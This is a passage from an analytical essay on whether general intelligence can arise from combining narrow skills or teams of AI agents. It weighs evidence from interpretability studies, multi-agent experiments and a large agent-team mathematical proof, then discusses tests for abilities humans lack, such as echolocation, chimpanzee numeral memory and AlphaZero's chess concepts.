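Two experiments suggest that these features improve reasoning and don't just accompany it. In the first, Kim and colleagues strengthened a pattern of activity in a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 that is linked to expressing surprise in conversation, and the model became more accurate. In the second, they rewarded models only for correct answers in the right format, but conversational features still became more common. Models first trained on dialogues also improved faster than models first trained on monologues, especially at the beginning.

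The evidence that the model contains several distinct reasoners is weaker. A person who writes "wait, that can't be right" has usually just noticed a mistake, so the same phrase from a model is weak evidence of a second reasoner. Even if the perspectives are distinct, each draws on the same parameters and the same broad knowledge of language and the world. They are therefore very different from the simple processes in Minsky's society, and offer little support for the claim that narrow parts are enough.

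### A shared workspace that nobody designed

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked inside a model for something like the workspace of global workspace theory. As a language model processes a token, each layer updates a long list of numbers, *h*, and the model chooses its next word from the final list. To interpret a list from a middle layer, they measured how a slight change in it would affect the final lists for that token and later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 texts:

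*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(middle)

Researchers can multiply a middle list by *J* and then apply the model's usual step for turning numbers into words. The result is the words that the list tends to make the model produce at some point. The averaging separates words the model is generally prone to produce from those it happens to produce in one text. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the method revealed "halfway" and "done" in the middle layers, though neither word was in the request or the answer.

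Only a few such words are strongly active at any time. Gurnee and colleagues use the name "J-space" for the set of states that a few of these words can describe. When they suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but had trouble with more complex reasoning that it did not write out. The J-space also interacts with more of the model's other parts than most internal patterns do, as we would expect of a format that many processes read and write. Training seems to have produced this shared format without anyone designing it.

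The resemblance to the brain is incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separable processors for different kinds of input, so the model has no obvious counterpart to the specialists in global workspace theory. Information also passes through the layers only once, rather than circulating as it does in the brain. Apart from some extensions, their method detects only concepts that fit in a single token, and they believe it captures the workspace only approximately. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see several close similarities with the human workspace. Their commentary is useful but not fully independent, because they exchanged several rounds of comments with one of Anthropic's researchers, and the study changed partly in response.

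The missing specialists matter more to the composition hypothesis than the missing circulation does. The J-space is evidence that a shared workspace helps a system combine information, as Baars's theory suggests, but not that the things sharing it are narrow abilities.

### One learner or many parts

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills, even though it is a simple, fixed rule with no understanding of the problem. Defenders of the composition hypothesis need a procedure like this to avoid a regress in which each combiner of skills requires another combiner. But the broad models in these experiments had a wide range of abilities before reinforcement learning began. Llama 3.1 could already follow instructions and reason about code when Yuan and colleagues taught it their functions.

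The networks in Abdulsalam and colleagues' rewriting task and in Shin and colleagues' experiments had no such background, so they are a fairer test. They learned to combine steps, but the abilities they gained were still narrow, such as crossing larger mazes or adding longer numbers. No model in any of these experiments started with only narrow abilities and ended with a broad one.

The Countdown result poses another problem for the hypothesis, because a skill that carries over from strings to arithmetic isn't narrow. Without this modest general skill, a model had the parts but couldn't use them together. The skill might consist of narrow mechanisms, such as one that stores an intermediate result and another that finds the innermost bracket, but we can't determine that from Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

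A large language model is therefore better evidence that a general learner can acquire its own parts than that general intelligence can be built from narrow abilities. A developer could still reject the label "general learner", because the training rule is simple and each thing the model learns may be narrow. But the developer would still be using one training process to produce the skills, the shared format and the selector together, rather than collecting finished skills and connecting them.

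## Combining several AI systems

Developers can have several separate AI systems work as a team instead of training one model to have every skill. The team might then have general intelligence before any single system does.

### General capability in a network

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed an early version of this idea, called Comprehensive AI Services. It describes advanced AI as a large collection of services that each do a limited kind of task, such as translating documents or designing circuits. Drexler thought superintelligent capabilities were more likely to come from coordinating such services than from one system that does everything. Some services develop new ones, so the collection can grow when nothing in it fits a task. As with DragonGod's ensemble, though, a service that could build another for any new task would already be close to general.

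In December 2025 Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed the idea into the patchwork AGI hypothesis in *Distributional AGI Safety*. Their example is a team of AI agents producing a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and agent D runs code to find trends in them. Agent A then writes the summary. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that the team can do financial analysis although no member can do it alone. But agent A has to know which pieces a financial report needs and how they fit together, so the objection about the selector applies to agent A.

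The economic argument for combining AI systems is that the best models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Suppose a company has 1,000 requests, and a leading model charges $1 for each. If specialised models can handle 900 of them at 5 cents each, the bill falls from $1,000 to $145. Savings like this could create a market for specialised agents and for software that directs work to them. However, the argument concerns price rather than ability, and the cheap agent might be a smaller general model rather than a narrow one.

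A patchwork AGI could appear gradually as skills accumulate, or quickly if someone introduced a much better orchestrator. It might not need a central orchestrator, because agents could find one another and buy the skills they lack. Some members could be people. Tomašev and colleagues would still call the result a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the people did only narrow tasks while the agents set the goals and coordinated the work.

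A generally intelligent network of AI agents would have no launch date, so observers would need other ways to recognise it. The main proposed sign is that the network routinely solves problems none of its members can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. Observers could also track how complex the best teams' tasks are, how often new partnerships produce new abilities, and whether stable groups of agents that communicate heavily begin to form.

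A team of ten AI agents usually does about ten times as much computation as one agent. For a fair comparison, a single agent should get the same total computation before anyone concludes that it can't solve a problem the team can.

### The record of agent teams

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues found failure rates of 41% to 87% across popular early systems of cooperating language models. The causes included badly specified roles, agents that misunderstood or ignored one another, and weak checking of results. These rates don't show whether a single agent would have done better.

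*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single agent with teams that worked independently, debated as equals, followed a coordinator, or combined a coordinator with direct discussion. On sequential planning, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%. On financial analysis, where agents can research separate questions at the same time, teams with a coordinator did about 81% better than the single agent.

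Training can make a team more useful. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 120 billion parameters to work in an organisation. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others, giving each a role such as data engineer. The copies share files and a message board, and can read one another's work. During training, every copy gets the same reward for the team's result, regardless of what it contributed. A time limit encourages them to work in parallel.

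After training, the eight-hire organisation beat a single copy of the model on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points higher. On a set of difficult mathematical proofs, it scored 39.0%, compared with 23.8% for the single copy. The organisation didn't help on the coding benchmarks. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same kind of organisation without this training, their scores fell on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. Working together therefore seems to be partly an ability that a model can learn.

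Most of the gain came from doing more computation. A single copy given as many tokens as the whole organisation used recovered about four fifths of the gain. Eight copies working separately, with a selector to choose the best answer, reached similar average scores. The organisation's clearest advantage was speed, which Zarov and colleagues estimate was about three times that of the single copy.

The philosopher Toby Ord reached a similar conclusion in *Swarm Scaling*, an essay from September 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes its main figures. A team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance. Each member therefore produced half as many as the single agent, and the team could in theory finish in half the time. More generally, multiplying the number of agents by *N* was worth as much as multiplying one agent's tokens by

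*N*^λ

where λ was between about 0.5 and 0.7. Ten times as many agents were worth only three to five times as many tokens. If this pattern continued to 10,000 agents, which is far from certain, they would be worth between 81 and 625 times the tokens of one.

This comparison may change on very long tasks, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. GPT-5.6 Sol's limit is a million tokens, and an agent that reasons for longer than that has to continue from a summary of its earlier work. Ord suggests that a single agent might then gain less from further thinking, which would make teams more competitive. But team members also have to rely on summaries of each other's work, so it is unclear how much teams would benefit.

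### Why some tasks gain and others lose

Measurable properties of a task can often predict which form of coordination will work best. The framework in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* used them to identify the best form for 87% of the configurations held back for testing.

The most obvious property is how many steps have to wait for others. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) models a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only when its prerequisites are finished. Suppose a report needs an hour of research on each of eight companies and then two hours to compare them. One agent would take ten hours. Eight agents could do the research at once and finish in three, if coordination took no time. If the task were ten one-hour steps that each depended on the one before, extra agents would save no time.

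This explains why teams may fail to help with sequential planning, but not why they do worse. They do worse partly because every decision can change the situation for everyone. If one agent uses the last bag of cement, another agent's plan to build a wall no longer works, and the team has to spend effort keeping its plans consistent. Discussion also multiplies the work. If four agents debate each of ten steps for three rounds, they run the model about 120 times, while an agent working alone runs it ten times. On a fixed budget, each of the team's runs has to be much shorter.

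*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models the choice between one strong agent and many weaker ones that vote on a yes-or-no question. Suppose an agent's edge over random guessing grows in proportion to *x*^β, where *x* is its share of the computation. Splitting a fixed budget among *n* agents divides each one's edge by *n*^β. If their errors are independent and the edge is small, a majority vote multiplies it by about 0.8√*n*. The team's edge, compared with that of one agent using the whole budget, is therefore about

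0.8√*n* ÷ *n*^β = 0.8 × *n*^(1/2 − β)

With 100 agents, the team's edge is about twice as large when β = 0.3, but only a third as large when β = 0.7. A large team is therefore better when extra thinking helps a single agent only a little, and worse when it helps a lot.

Copies of the same model are likely to share mistakes, so their votes add less than this formula implies. Communication can make the problem worse. *AgentFugue* (2026), which lets agents share intermediate reasoning, warns that they may settle on one approach too early if they all read the same prominent notes. A wrong conclusion can also spread to the whole team. Agents that work separately avoid both risks but may repeat one another's work.

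It also matters whether a task needs many results or only one good one. Chai scores a simulated team by the share of steps it finishes, which suits a search for security flaws because every extra find is useful. Chai's separate score for the best result the team finds suits a search for a proof, where a thousand failed attempts do no harm if one succeeds and the team can tell which.

### How errors build up in a chain

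Small errors add up over a chain of steps in a team's work, just as they do inside a single model. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

10 steps: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

20 steps: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Passing work from one specialist to another doesn't change this calculation, but it can make individual steps less reliable if information gets lost.

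Checking between steps can help a lot. Suppose a checker catches 90% of mistakes, never rejects correct work, and sends each mistake it catches back for one more attempt. A step then succeeds with probability

0.95 + (0.05 × 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 99.3%

The chance of finishing ten steps correctly rises from 60% to 93%, and the chance of finishing twenty rises from 36% to 86%. The twenty-step task needs about one extra step on average, plus the checks. If the same checker looked only at the final result and could send the whole task back once, the chance of finishing all twenty steps correctly would be about 57%, and the team would repeat more than eleven steps on average.

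The checker has to be good, however. If it caught only half of the mistakes, the chance of getting all twenty steps right would rise only to 59%. A copy of the model that did the work could easily miss that many, because it might misread the instructions in the same way. A program that runs the code or verifies the proof is usually a more independent check.

In real tasks, mistakes often do less damage than this calculation suggests, because a later step can reveal an earlier mistake. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) describes how errors accumulate when agents use many tools in a row, and how a lasting workspace with files, logs and verification procedures helps agents recover from them. When Anthropic set a team of agents to look for software vulnerabilities, the agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each submission was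 new and valid. The team ran Claude Mythos Preview and found 266 vulnerabilities.

Zarov and colleagues' organisations of AI agents learned to check work more often without a specific reward for doing so. During training, the share of attempts that included a review by another agent rose from 40% to 67%. The share of opening plans that divided the work by component fell from 71% to 36%, while the share that planned to build, test and review the work in turn rose from 22% to 49%.

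### Roles that nobody assigned

In these organisations, a chief executive assigns the roles. *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, September 2026) presents a mathematical model in which roles form by themselves, and applies it to patchwork AGI.

The agents meet in pairs, and each one chooses to go or to defer, like two drivers at either end of a narrow bridge. If both go, each loses 1 point. If both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2, an average of 4. Without a way to tell who should go, self-interested agents end up choosing at random and average 2.5. A reliable signal therefore raises each agent's average by 1.5 points per meeting.

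The signal comes from the agents' reputations. Each agent has a record of its past choices, which fades over time and which others can read only imperfectly. The agent that seems to have gone more often goes again, and its partner defers. Both choices then enter their records, so a small difference that arose by chance can grow into a lasting role. Whether it grows or fades depends on a quantity called the loop gain:

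loop gain = persistence of identity × ability to interpret signals × quality of the channel × strength of the shared rule

Roles form when the gain is greater than 1. At a gain of 0.9, differences between agents fade. If the platform's operator then reduces the noise in the signals by a fifth, the gain rises to 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.13, and roles begin to form. A modest improvement in communication can change how the whole population behaves, and changes in the other three factors could have the same effect.

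When there are many kinds of encounter, each has its own threshold. As the gain increases, roles appear in one kind of encounter after another if the shared rules differ in strength, but many sets of roles can appear together if the rules are almost equally strong. An operator might still anticipate this, because the variation between agents' records grows in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 − gain). It is twice its normal level at a gain of 0.5 and ten times that level at 0.9.

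The model makes assumptions that may not hold for real AI agents. It covers only two-role games in which players benefit from making opposite choices, and the kinds of game are fixed in advance. Agents also need lasting identities that others can recognise. Many AI agents start each task with no record of earlier partners, so the gain could be close to zero.

More importantly for the composition hypothesis, the agents learn only who should go first, so a population could divide its roles perfectly and still be unable to solve an unfamiliar problem. The model suggests that organisation could appear suddenly in a network, but it doesn't show that general intelligence would appear with it.

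### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The most impressive result from a team of agents is a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for about 90 years. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that a fluid that starts at rest, with a smooth force acting on it, can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without limit within a finite time.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff divided AI agents into groups, gave the groups different versions of the problem, and encouraged them to try a variety of approaches. Agents could run code and message others in their own group. Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution to build on.

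The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into a form a computer could check. Work on the problem produced 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

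The problem suited a large team because agents could try many approaches in parallel, only one approach had to work, and a computer could verify the result. The team's speed also mattered, because one agent writing at the same rate as each of the 10,000 would have needed about a century to produce all 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million per agent.

But this doesn't show that the team could do something no member could do with enough time. OpenAI reports no run in which one agent, or many agents that couldn't communicate, had the same amount of computation. The agents also didn't coordinate entirely by themselves. Staff used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others, including the group that found the proof. People also chose the problem and decided when to concentrate on it. This is more than the narrow human help that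 Tomašev and colleagues would allow in a patchwork AGI.

The team's members were not narrow either, since every agent ran on a model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Zarov and colleagues' organisations also consist of copies of one general model. A data engineer differs from the chief executive only in its instructions, tools and what it has read. These successes are therefore weak evidence that narrow systems could become general by working together.

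A better test would take a team whose members, including the orchestrator, can each do only one family of tasks, and give it problems that nobody had prepared it for. Developers have little commercial reason to build such a team as long as general models work well as members. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that developers will stop assigning fixed roles to agents and instead train models to start and coordinate as many copies as a task requires.

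## What would count as an ability humans lack

Most of the abilities discussed so far, such as planning, arithmetic and writing code, are ones people also have. We need to know what an ability that no human has would look like before asking what it could add.

Non-human abilities, as defined earlier, are those that no unaided human has to any useful degree. "Unaided" matters because people with telescopes, calculators and computers can do most of what machines can. "No human" means that a talent counts as human even if only one person in a million has it. "Useful degree" excludes flukes, such as guessing a six-digit code once in a million attempts.

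A fact that nobody knows yet doesn't count as an ability humans lack, because people could use it as soon as they learned it. An unusual way of getting an ordinary result doesn't count either. Burnell and colleagues expect AI systems to have cognitive processes that people lack, but they measure only what a system can accomplish. In their framework, a program that added numbers in a way no brain does would count as good at arithmetic.

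### Bostrom's unrealised talents

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5*, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is best at work that divides into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, but it need not be faster or better at the tasks they can do.

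Suppose an archaeologist needs a year to translate a collection of clay tablets. A mind that ran a million times faster would finish in about half a minute, and a thousand archaeologists sharing the tablets might finish in an afternoon. But if no human way of thinking could decipher the script, more speed or more archaeologists wouldn't help, and the job would need a quality superintelligence.

Bostrom explains quality of intelligence by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a particular mental capability with those who lack it. Yudkowsky similarly says that six people have a fair advantage over one person, but one person has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. People have a remarkable talent for interpreting what they see, and Bostrom suggests that other talents of this sort may be possible even though no human has them.

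The way evolution works gives some reason to believe that there are useful mental abilities humans lack. A complicated feature evolves only if each step towards it is useful, because evolution can't plan several changes together. In Yudkowsky's example, an eye needs five genes, and 20% of a population has each gene independently of the others, so only one individual in 3,125 has all five. A mental talent that needed several new parts at once might therefore never have evolved, however useful it would be, whereas an engineer could add all the parts at the same time. This argument makes it likely that some useful abilities never evolved, but it doesn't show which ones.

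Bostrom also thinks the three forms of superintelligence could eventually do the same things, because each could build the others. A very fast mind with no new talents might design one that had them. People might build such a mind too, which is another reason for the word "unaided".

In *Quality superintelligence*, Pablo and Leo define quality superintelligence as being at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". This definition leaves open how to tell a difference in quality from a very large difference in quantity.

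### Five kinds and a test

Candidates for non-human abilities fall into five kinds:

1. More of an ability that people have, such as the speed and memory to read every newspaper in the world before breakfast.
2. A new sense, such as feeling the direction of a magnetic field.
3. A new way of representing a familiar domain, such as taking in a country's tax law as easily as people take in a face.
4. A new operation on one's own mind, such as copying it, merging it with another or passing on directly what it has learned.
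5. A new kind of inference, meaning a reliable way to get from evidence to a conclusion that people can't use even after someone shows it to them.

Two questions can sort the abilities that humans might lack. First, could anyone learn to do the thing without tools, given as much teaching and practice as they wanted? If so, it is a human ability, even if nobody has learned it yet. If not, would more speed, memory and patience be enough? Imagine a woman who thinks in ordinary human ways but never forgets anything, never gets tired and has a thousand years. The ability differs from human ones in degree if she could do it, and in kind if she still couldn't.

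To count as having an ability, a person has to understand the method she uses, not just follow someone else's list of steps. Otherwise she could carry out any computer program by hand, and hardly any way of thinking could differ in kind from ours. Whether it is fair to exclude following steps without understanding them is part of the dispute over whether human minds are universal.

The first kind of ability differs from human abilities only in degree, by definition. The fourth is the clearest difference in kind, because no amount of patience would let the woman make a second copy of her memories. A new sense also differs in kind, but people may lack an organ for it rather than a way of thinking. Whether new representations and new inferences differ in kind has to be judged case by case.

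A difference in degree can matter more than a difference in kind. According to *Superintelligence 5*, digital components can be ten million times faster than neurons. In practice, a discovery that would take an ordinary person a thousand years is as unreachable as one that no human way of thinking could produce.

### A sense for computer code

The most detailed proposal for an ability humans lack is a sense for computer code. People see a chair without reasoning about patches of light, because the visual cortex has already found its edges and surfaces. They have no similar brain area for code, so they have to reason out what a program does. In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposes a part of an artificial mind that would perceive features of code as the visual cortex perceives features of a scene.

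A sense for code would begin with small features. It might detect, for example, that a line uses a stored memory address without checking that the address leads anywhere. From these it would build up to larger features, such as how cleanly the whole program divides into parts. It would supply perceptions for the rest of the mind to think about, but it wouldn't write code or decide what was good about it. Similarly, the visual cortex detects the edge of a knife, and the idea that a sharp edge is useful comes later, from other parts of the mind.

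Yudkowsky suggests producing these perceptions by simulating each line on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones. Suppose a program calculates a shop's average sale by dividing the day's takings by the number of customers. This gives a sensible result on most inputs but fails on any day without customers. A mind with this sense would notice those failures at once, whereas a human programmer would have to think to check what happens when there are no customers.

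A compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, can detect some of the same features. Yudkowsky doesn't count it as a sense because it isn't part of a larger mind that could form concepts from those features. Deep Blue had no sense for chess either, since it analysed individual boards without noticing patterns that recurred across its whole search. A sense for code would be useless on its own, so it is less like a narrow ability than like a faculty that many programming tasks would use.

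*Sensory modality for code* tries to work out the details of a sense for code by comparison with football-playing robots. Their vision system turns a camera's picture into a short list of positions and discards details such as the robots' texture. A sense for code would keep what each piece of a program does and discard how its author happened to write it. It might replace several lines with a labelled box, then put several boxes inside a larger one. Ideally, an AI could rewrite the program from the labels alone. The post does not solve the problem of how to produce the labels.

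Part of this difficulty is permanent, because no procedure can determine in every case whether two programs do the same thing. But sight is also fallible, as the Müller-Lyer illusion shows, and it is still extremely useful.

#### Do current coding models have one?

AI systems have become very good at working with large programs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions that AI translated the 500,000-line program Bun from one programming language to another in under two weeks. It also mentions a system that found and checked nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted fixes for them.

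These results show how well the systems work with code, but not how they represent it. The translation proceeded at more than 35,000 lines a day. A programmer translating 1,000 lines a day could have finished in 500 days, so speed alone might account for the achievement. AI agents can also run a program and read the results, but that is closer to using testing tools, as programmers do, than to seeing.

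There are arguments both for and against the idea that models form different abstractions from people. Genewein and colleagues describe Neil Lawrence's view that people form broad abstractions because they can take in and pass on information only slowly. A machine that reads several books in seconds has less need to simplify, so it might never form such abstractions, or might form very different and more detailed ones. But models train on text and code that people wrote, which seems to teach them to reason with human abstractions.

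Researchers could test this more directly by deleting a program's comments and replacing every meaningful name with a random one. Programmers depend on names like "total" and "customer", so they would slow down a lot. A system that perceived what the code does should perform almost as well as before. Researchers could also give the name "sort" to code that only reverses a list, and check whether the system mistakes it for code that sorts.

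Even a perfect sense for code might differ from human programming only in degree. Good programmers already recognise many short patterns at a glance. The patient woman, given a thousand years, could trace every line of a large program on a thousand inputs and find the same faults. She could probably also work out what a photograph shows from a list of its three million colour values, but nobody would say that she saw it. The difference is one of degree if we judge by results, but it looks more like one of kind if we judge by what a mind can take in at once and then use in further thought.

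### Bat sonar and a chimpanzee's memory

Some animals do things that seem beyond people, so they offer a way to try out the test. Bats find their way in the dark by making high-pitched calls and listening for the echoes. Some blind people do this too, by clicking their tongues, so it is no longer a clear example of a sense that humans lack.

In *Human Click-Based Echolocation of Distance*, Thaler, De Vos and colleagues (2019) tested eight blind people who had echolocated with clicks every day for more than three years. They could detect when an object half a metre away moved by 3 centimetres, which changes the echo's arrival time by less than 0.2 milliseconds. At a metre and a half, they could detect a change of 7 centimetres. Some experts can identify flat shapes by moving their heads as they click, according to *Effectiveness of time-varying echo information for target geometry identification*,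 which examines whether people can learn more by copying bats' strategies.

People can also learn to echolocate without years of blindness. In *Human click-based echolocation*, Norman, Dodsworth and colleagues (2021) trained blind and sighted people aged 21 to 79 for about 40 hours, in 20 two-hour sessions over ten weeks. Both groups improved considerably on every measure, and some people did about as well as experts on some tasks. *Changes in primary visual and auditory cortex of blind and sighted adults* reports that the same training programme changed parts of the brain that process sight and sound.

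Echolocation is therefore a human ability that most people never learn. Bats are still far more precise and can detect differences of a millimetre or less. The patient woman couldn't match this in a thousand years, so under the test it counts as a difference in kind. But the difference is mostly in equipment, because bats use ultrasound and very short calls, which human ears and mouths can't handle. The training results suggest that human brains could make some use of such echoes if a device brought them into the range of hearing.

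#### Ayumu and the numbers

The second case is Ayumu, a young chimpanzee. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa showed Ayumu five numerals in random places on a touchscreen for 210 milliseconds, then covered them with white squares. Ayumu had to touch the squares in numerical order. Random touching would succeed once in 120 attempts, but Ayumu succeeded about 79% of the time, and none of nine people came close. Science News' *Chimp Champ* reported Matsuzawa's suggestion that Ayumu had something like the photographic memory that a few young children have and later lose.

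The comparison was flawed because Ayumu had practised for many sessions and the people hadn't practised at all. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, found that two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practising the same task. Cook and Wilson (2010) reported that two university students did substantially better than Ayumu after enough practice.

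That answers the question for five numerals but not for longer lists. In *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan turned the task into an online game that about 170 people played. Sixty-six of them scored within 5% of Ayumu with five numerals, though the game was slightly easier because it always used 1 to 5 instead of a random selection. With nine numerals, players succeeded in only 75 of 2,347 attempts, and the best player at this level got 18% right. Chimpanzees have reportedly got 80% right with eight.

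Players touched the first of nine numerals correctly about 80% of the time, so they probably saw the numbers but forgot where they were. People can remember the positions of numbers, though imperfectly, so any remaining advantage for chimpanzees is a difference in degree. Even this advantage may not be in working memory. *Humans 1, Chimps 0* describes a 2022 review in which Read and colleagues put chimpanzees' working memory at about two items, below that of human adults, and question whether the numeral task measures working memory at all.

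Ayumu's case shows why the first question has to allow for practice. An ordinary adult's first attempt at a task is a poor guide to what humans can't do, and comparing a highly trained AI system with an untrained person could be just as misleading.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became better at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it is a promising place to look for a new way of representing a familiar domain. It also has much in common with human players, since *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be detected in its network's activity.

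Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't have. When AlphaZero considers a position, it compares possible continuations, and each position in a continuation produces a list of numbers in the network. They represented a concept as a second list, *v*, that separates a continuation AlphaZero chose from ones it rejected. They measured how strongly a position showed the concept by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. For example, if *v* is (0, 1, 0), a position whose list is (3, 5, 2) scores 5 and one whose list is (4, 2, 2) scores 2. They looked for a *v* that gave the chosen continuation the higher score at every step, with as few non-zero entries as possible. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, they reversed the comparison.

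This produced many candidates, so they applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions using the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of candidates. The second tested whether the concept was new. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Together, the filters would leave about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

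Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on these concepts without help. Next, they saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, with no explanation, and finally they tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. Together, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before seeing the solutions and 24 of 51 (47%) afterward. The one who gained most went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the one who gained least went from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15.

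In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square at once. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, where it tempted the opponent to push a pawn, and then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the black king's defences, which made it worthwhile, several moves later, to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade that players normally avoid. Each idea was familiar, but the combination surprised the grandmaster.

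The study was small, and no control group tried both sets of puzzles without the lesson. The second set may have been easier, or the grandmasters may just have learned to look for strange moves. If they did learn AlphaZero's concepts from a few examples, the concepts fail the first question of the test, because they are knowledge that humans lacked rather than an ability that humans can't have.

But Schut and colleagues looked for teachable concepts, so the study was not designed to find one that people can't learn. Most of the candidates they discarded were useless, already familiar or hard to teach to another program. The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts they studied, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The other five might be beyond human players, or four puzzles might not have been enough to learn them.

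Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found more direct signs of unfamiliar representations in another chess model. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in its deeper ones, which matter more to how well it plays. They call the deeper representations "alien", but low accuracy shows only that human concepts are hard to find there. The deeper layers might contain concepts that no person could learn, or ones that a grandmaster could learn with good teaching.

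### Copying a mind and pooling what it learns

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, all of which grow as computers improve. The test divides them evenly:

| Advantage | What it makes possible | Difference from humans |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds | Degree |
| Processing speed | Thinking faster, or about more things at once | Degree |
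| Working memory and memorisation | Keeping far more in mind, and remembering much of the internet | Degree |
| Independence from hardware | Moving to a different computer, perhaps while running | Kind |
| Exact copying | Starting, pausing and restoring copies with all their memories | Kind |
| Sharing of experience | Letting many copies learn from what each one did | Kind |

The last and most unusual advantage is that identical copies of a model can share the changes that learning makes to their parameters. By contrast, a surgeon who has done 5,000 operations can describe them to a student, but the student still has to practise for years. Suppose three copies of a model do different work, and learning from it would change one parameter by +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04 respectively. The average change is +0.02, so if the parameter started at 0.50, it becomes 0.52 in all three. If 1,000 copies each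 work for a day and pool their learning this way, each copy ends the day having learned from more than two and a half years of combined experience.

Developers already average changes like these during training, but as with model merging, this works only while the copies stay very similar. Sharing recordings of what each copy saw and did is more flexible, but Genewein and colleagues note that watching someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make them. By contrast, the AI agents in the teams described earlier mostly exchanged messages and files, as human colleagues do.

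Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might be able to observe and adjust how it forms memories or divides its attention, which people can't do by introspection. AIs might also pass thoughts and skills to one another directly, so the clear line people have between an individual and a group might not apply to them.

Copying becomes a cognitive ability of an AI system when the system can use it to solve a problem. A backup doesn't qualify, because an engineer makes it from outside the system. Suppose an AI has to judge a legal dispute. It could make two copies of itself, have each prepare one side without seeing the other's work, and then combine what both had learned. A human judge can read two lawyers' arguments, but she can't remember having prepared both cases without either one influencing the other. If an AI system could do this and it led to better judgements, the system would clearly have an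 ability that humans lack.

### Looking for a new kind of inference

The fifth kind is the hardest to find. Schut and colleagues point out that machines can surpass people through computing power, new ways of reasoning about familiar knowledge, or knowledge that people lack. Most of the impressive results involve the first or the third.

The best-known surprise in a game is move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Neither Lee nor the commentators expected it, and Schut and colleagues use it as an example of superhuman knowledge. But players have discussed the move ever since, which suggests they can understand at least some of its point.

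Machine proofs don't seem to qualify either. A person reading 300 tokens a minute without sleep would need more than 800 years to read everything that OpenAI's agents wrote while they worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. The patient woman would have time, and each step of a proof that a computer can check follows a rule she could learn.

A stronger candidate would be a system that made accurate predictions for reasons nobody could follow. Suppose it predicted from hospital records which patients would become ill, and doctors who studied its method for years still did no better than before. Even then, the system might differ from the doctors only in degree. If it were adding up 10,000 weak clues, each of which a doctor could understand, the doctors would lack only time and memory. The method would count as a new kind of inference only if it couldn't be broken down into steps a person could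 understand, and failing to find such steps doesn't prove there are none.

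## Whether human minds already have every kind of ability

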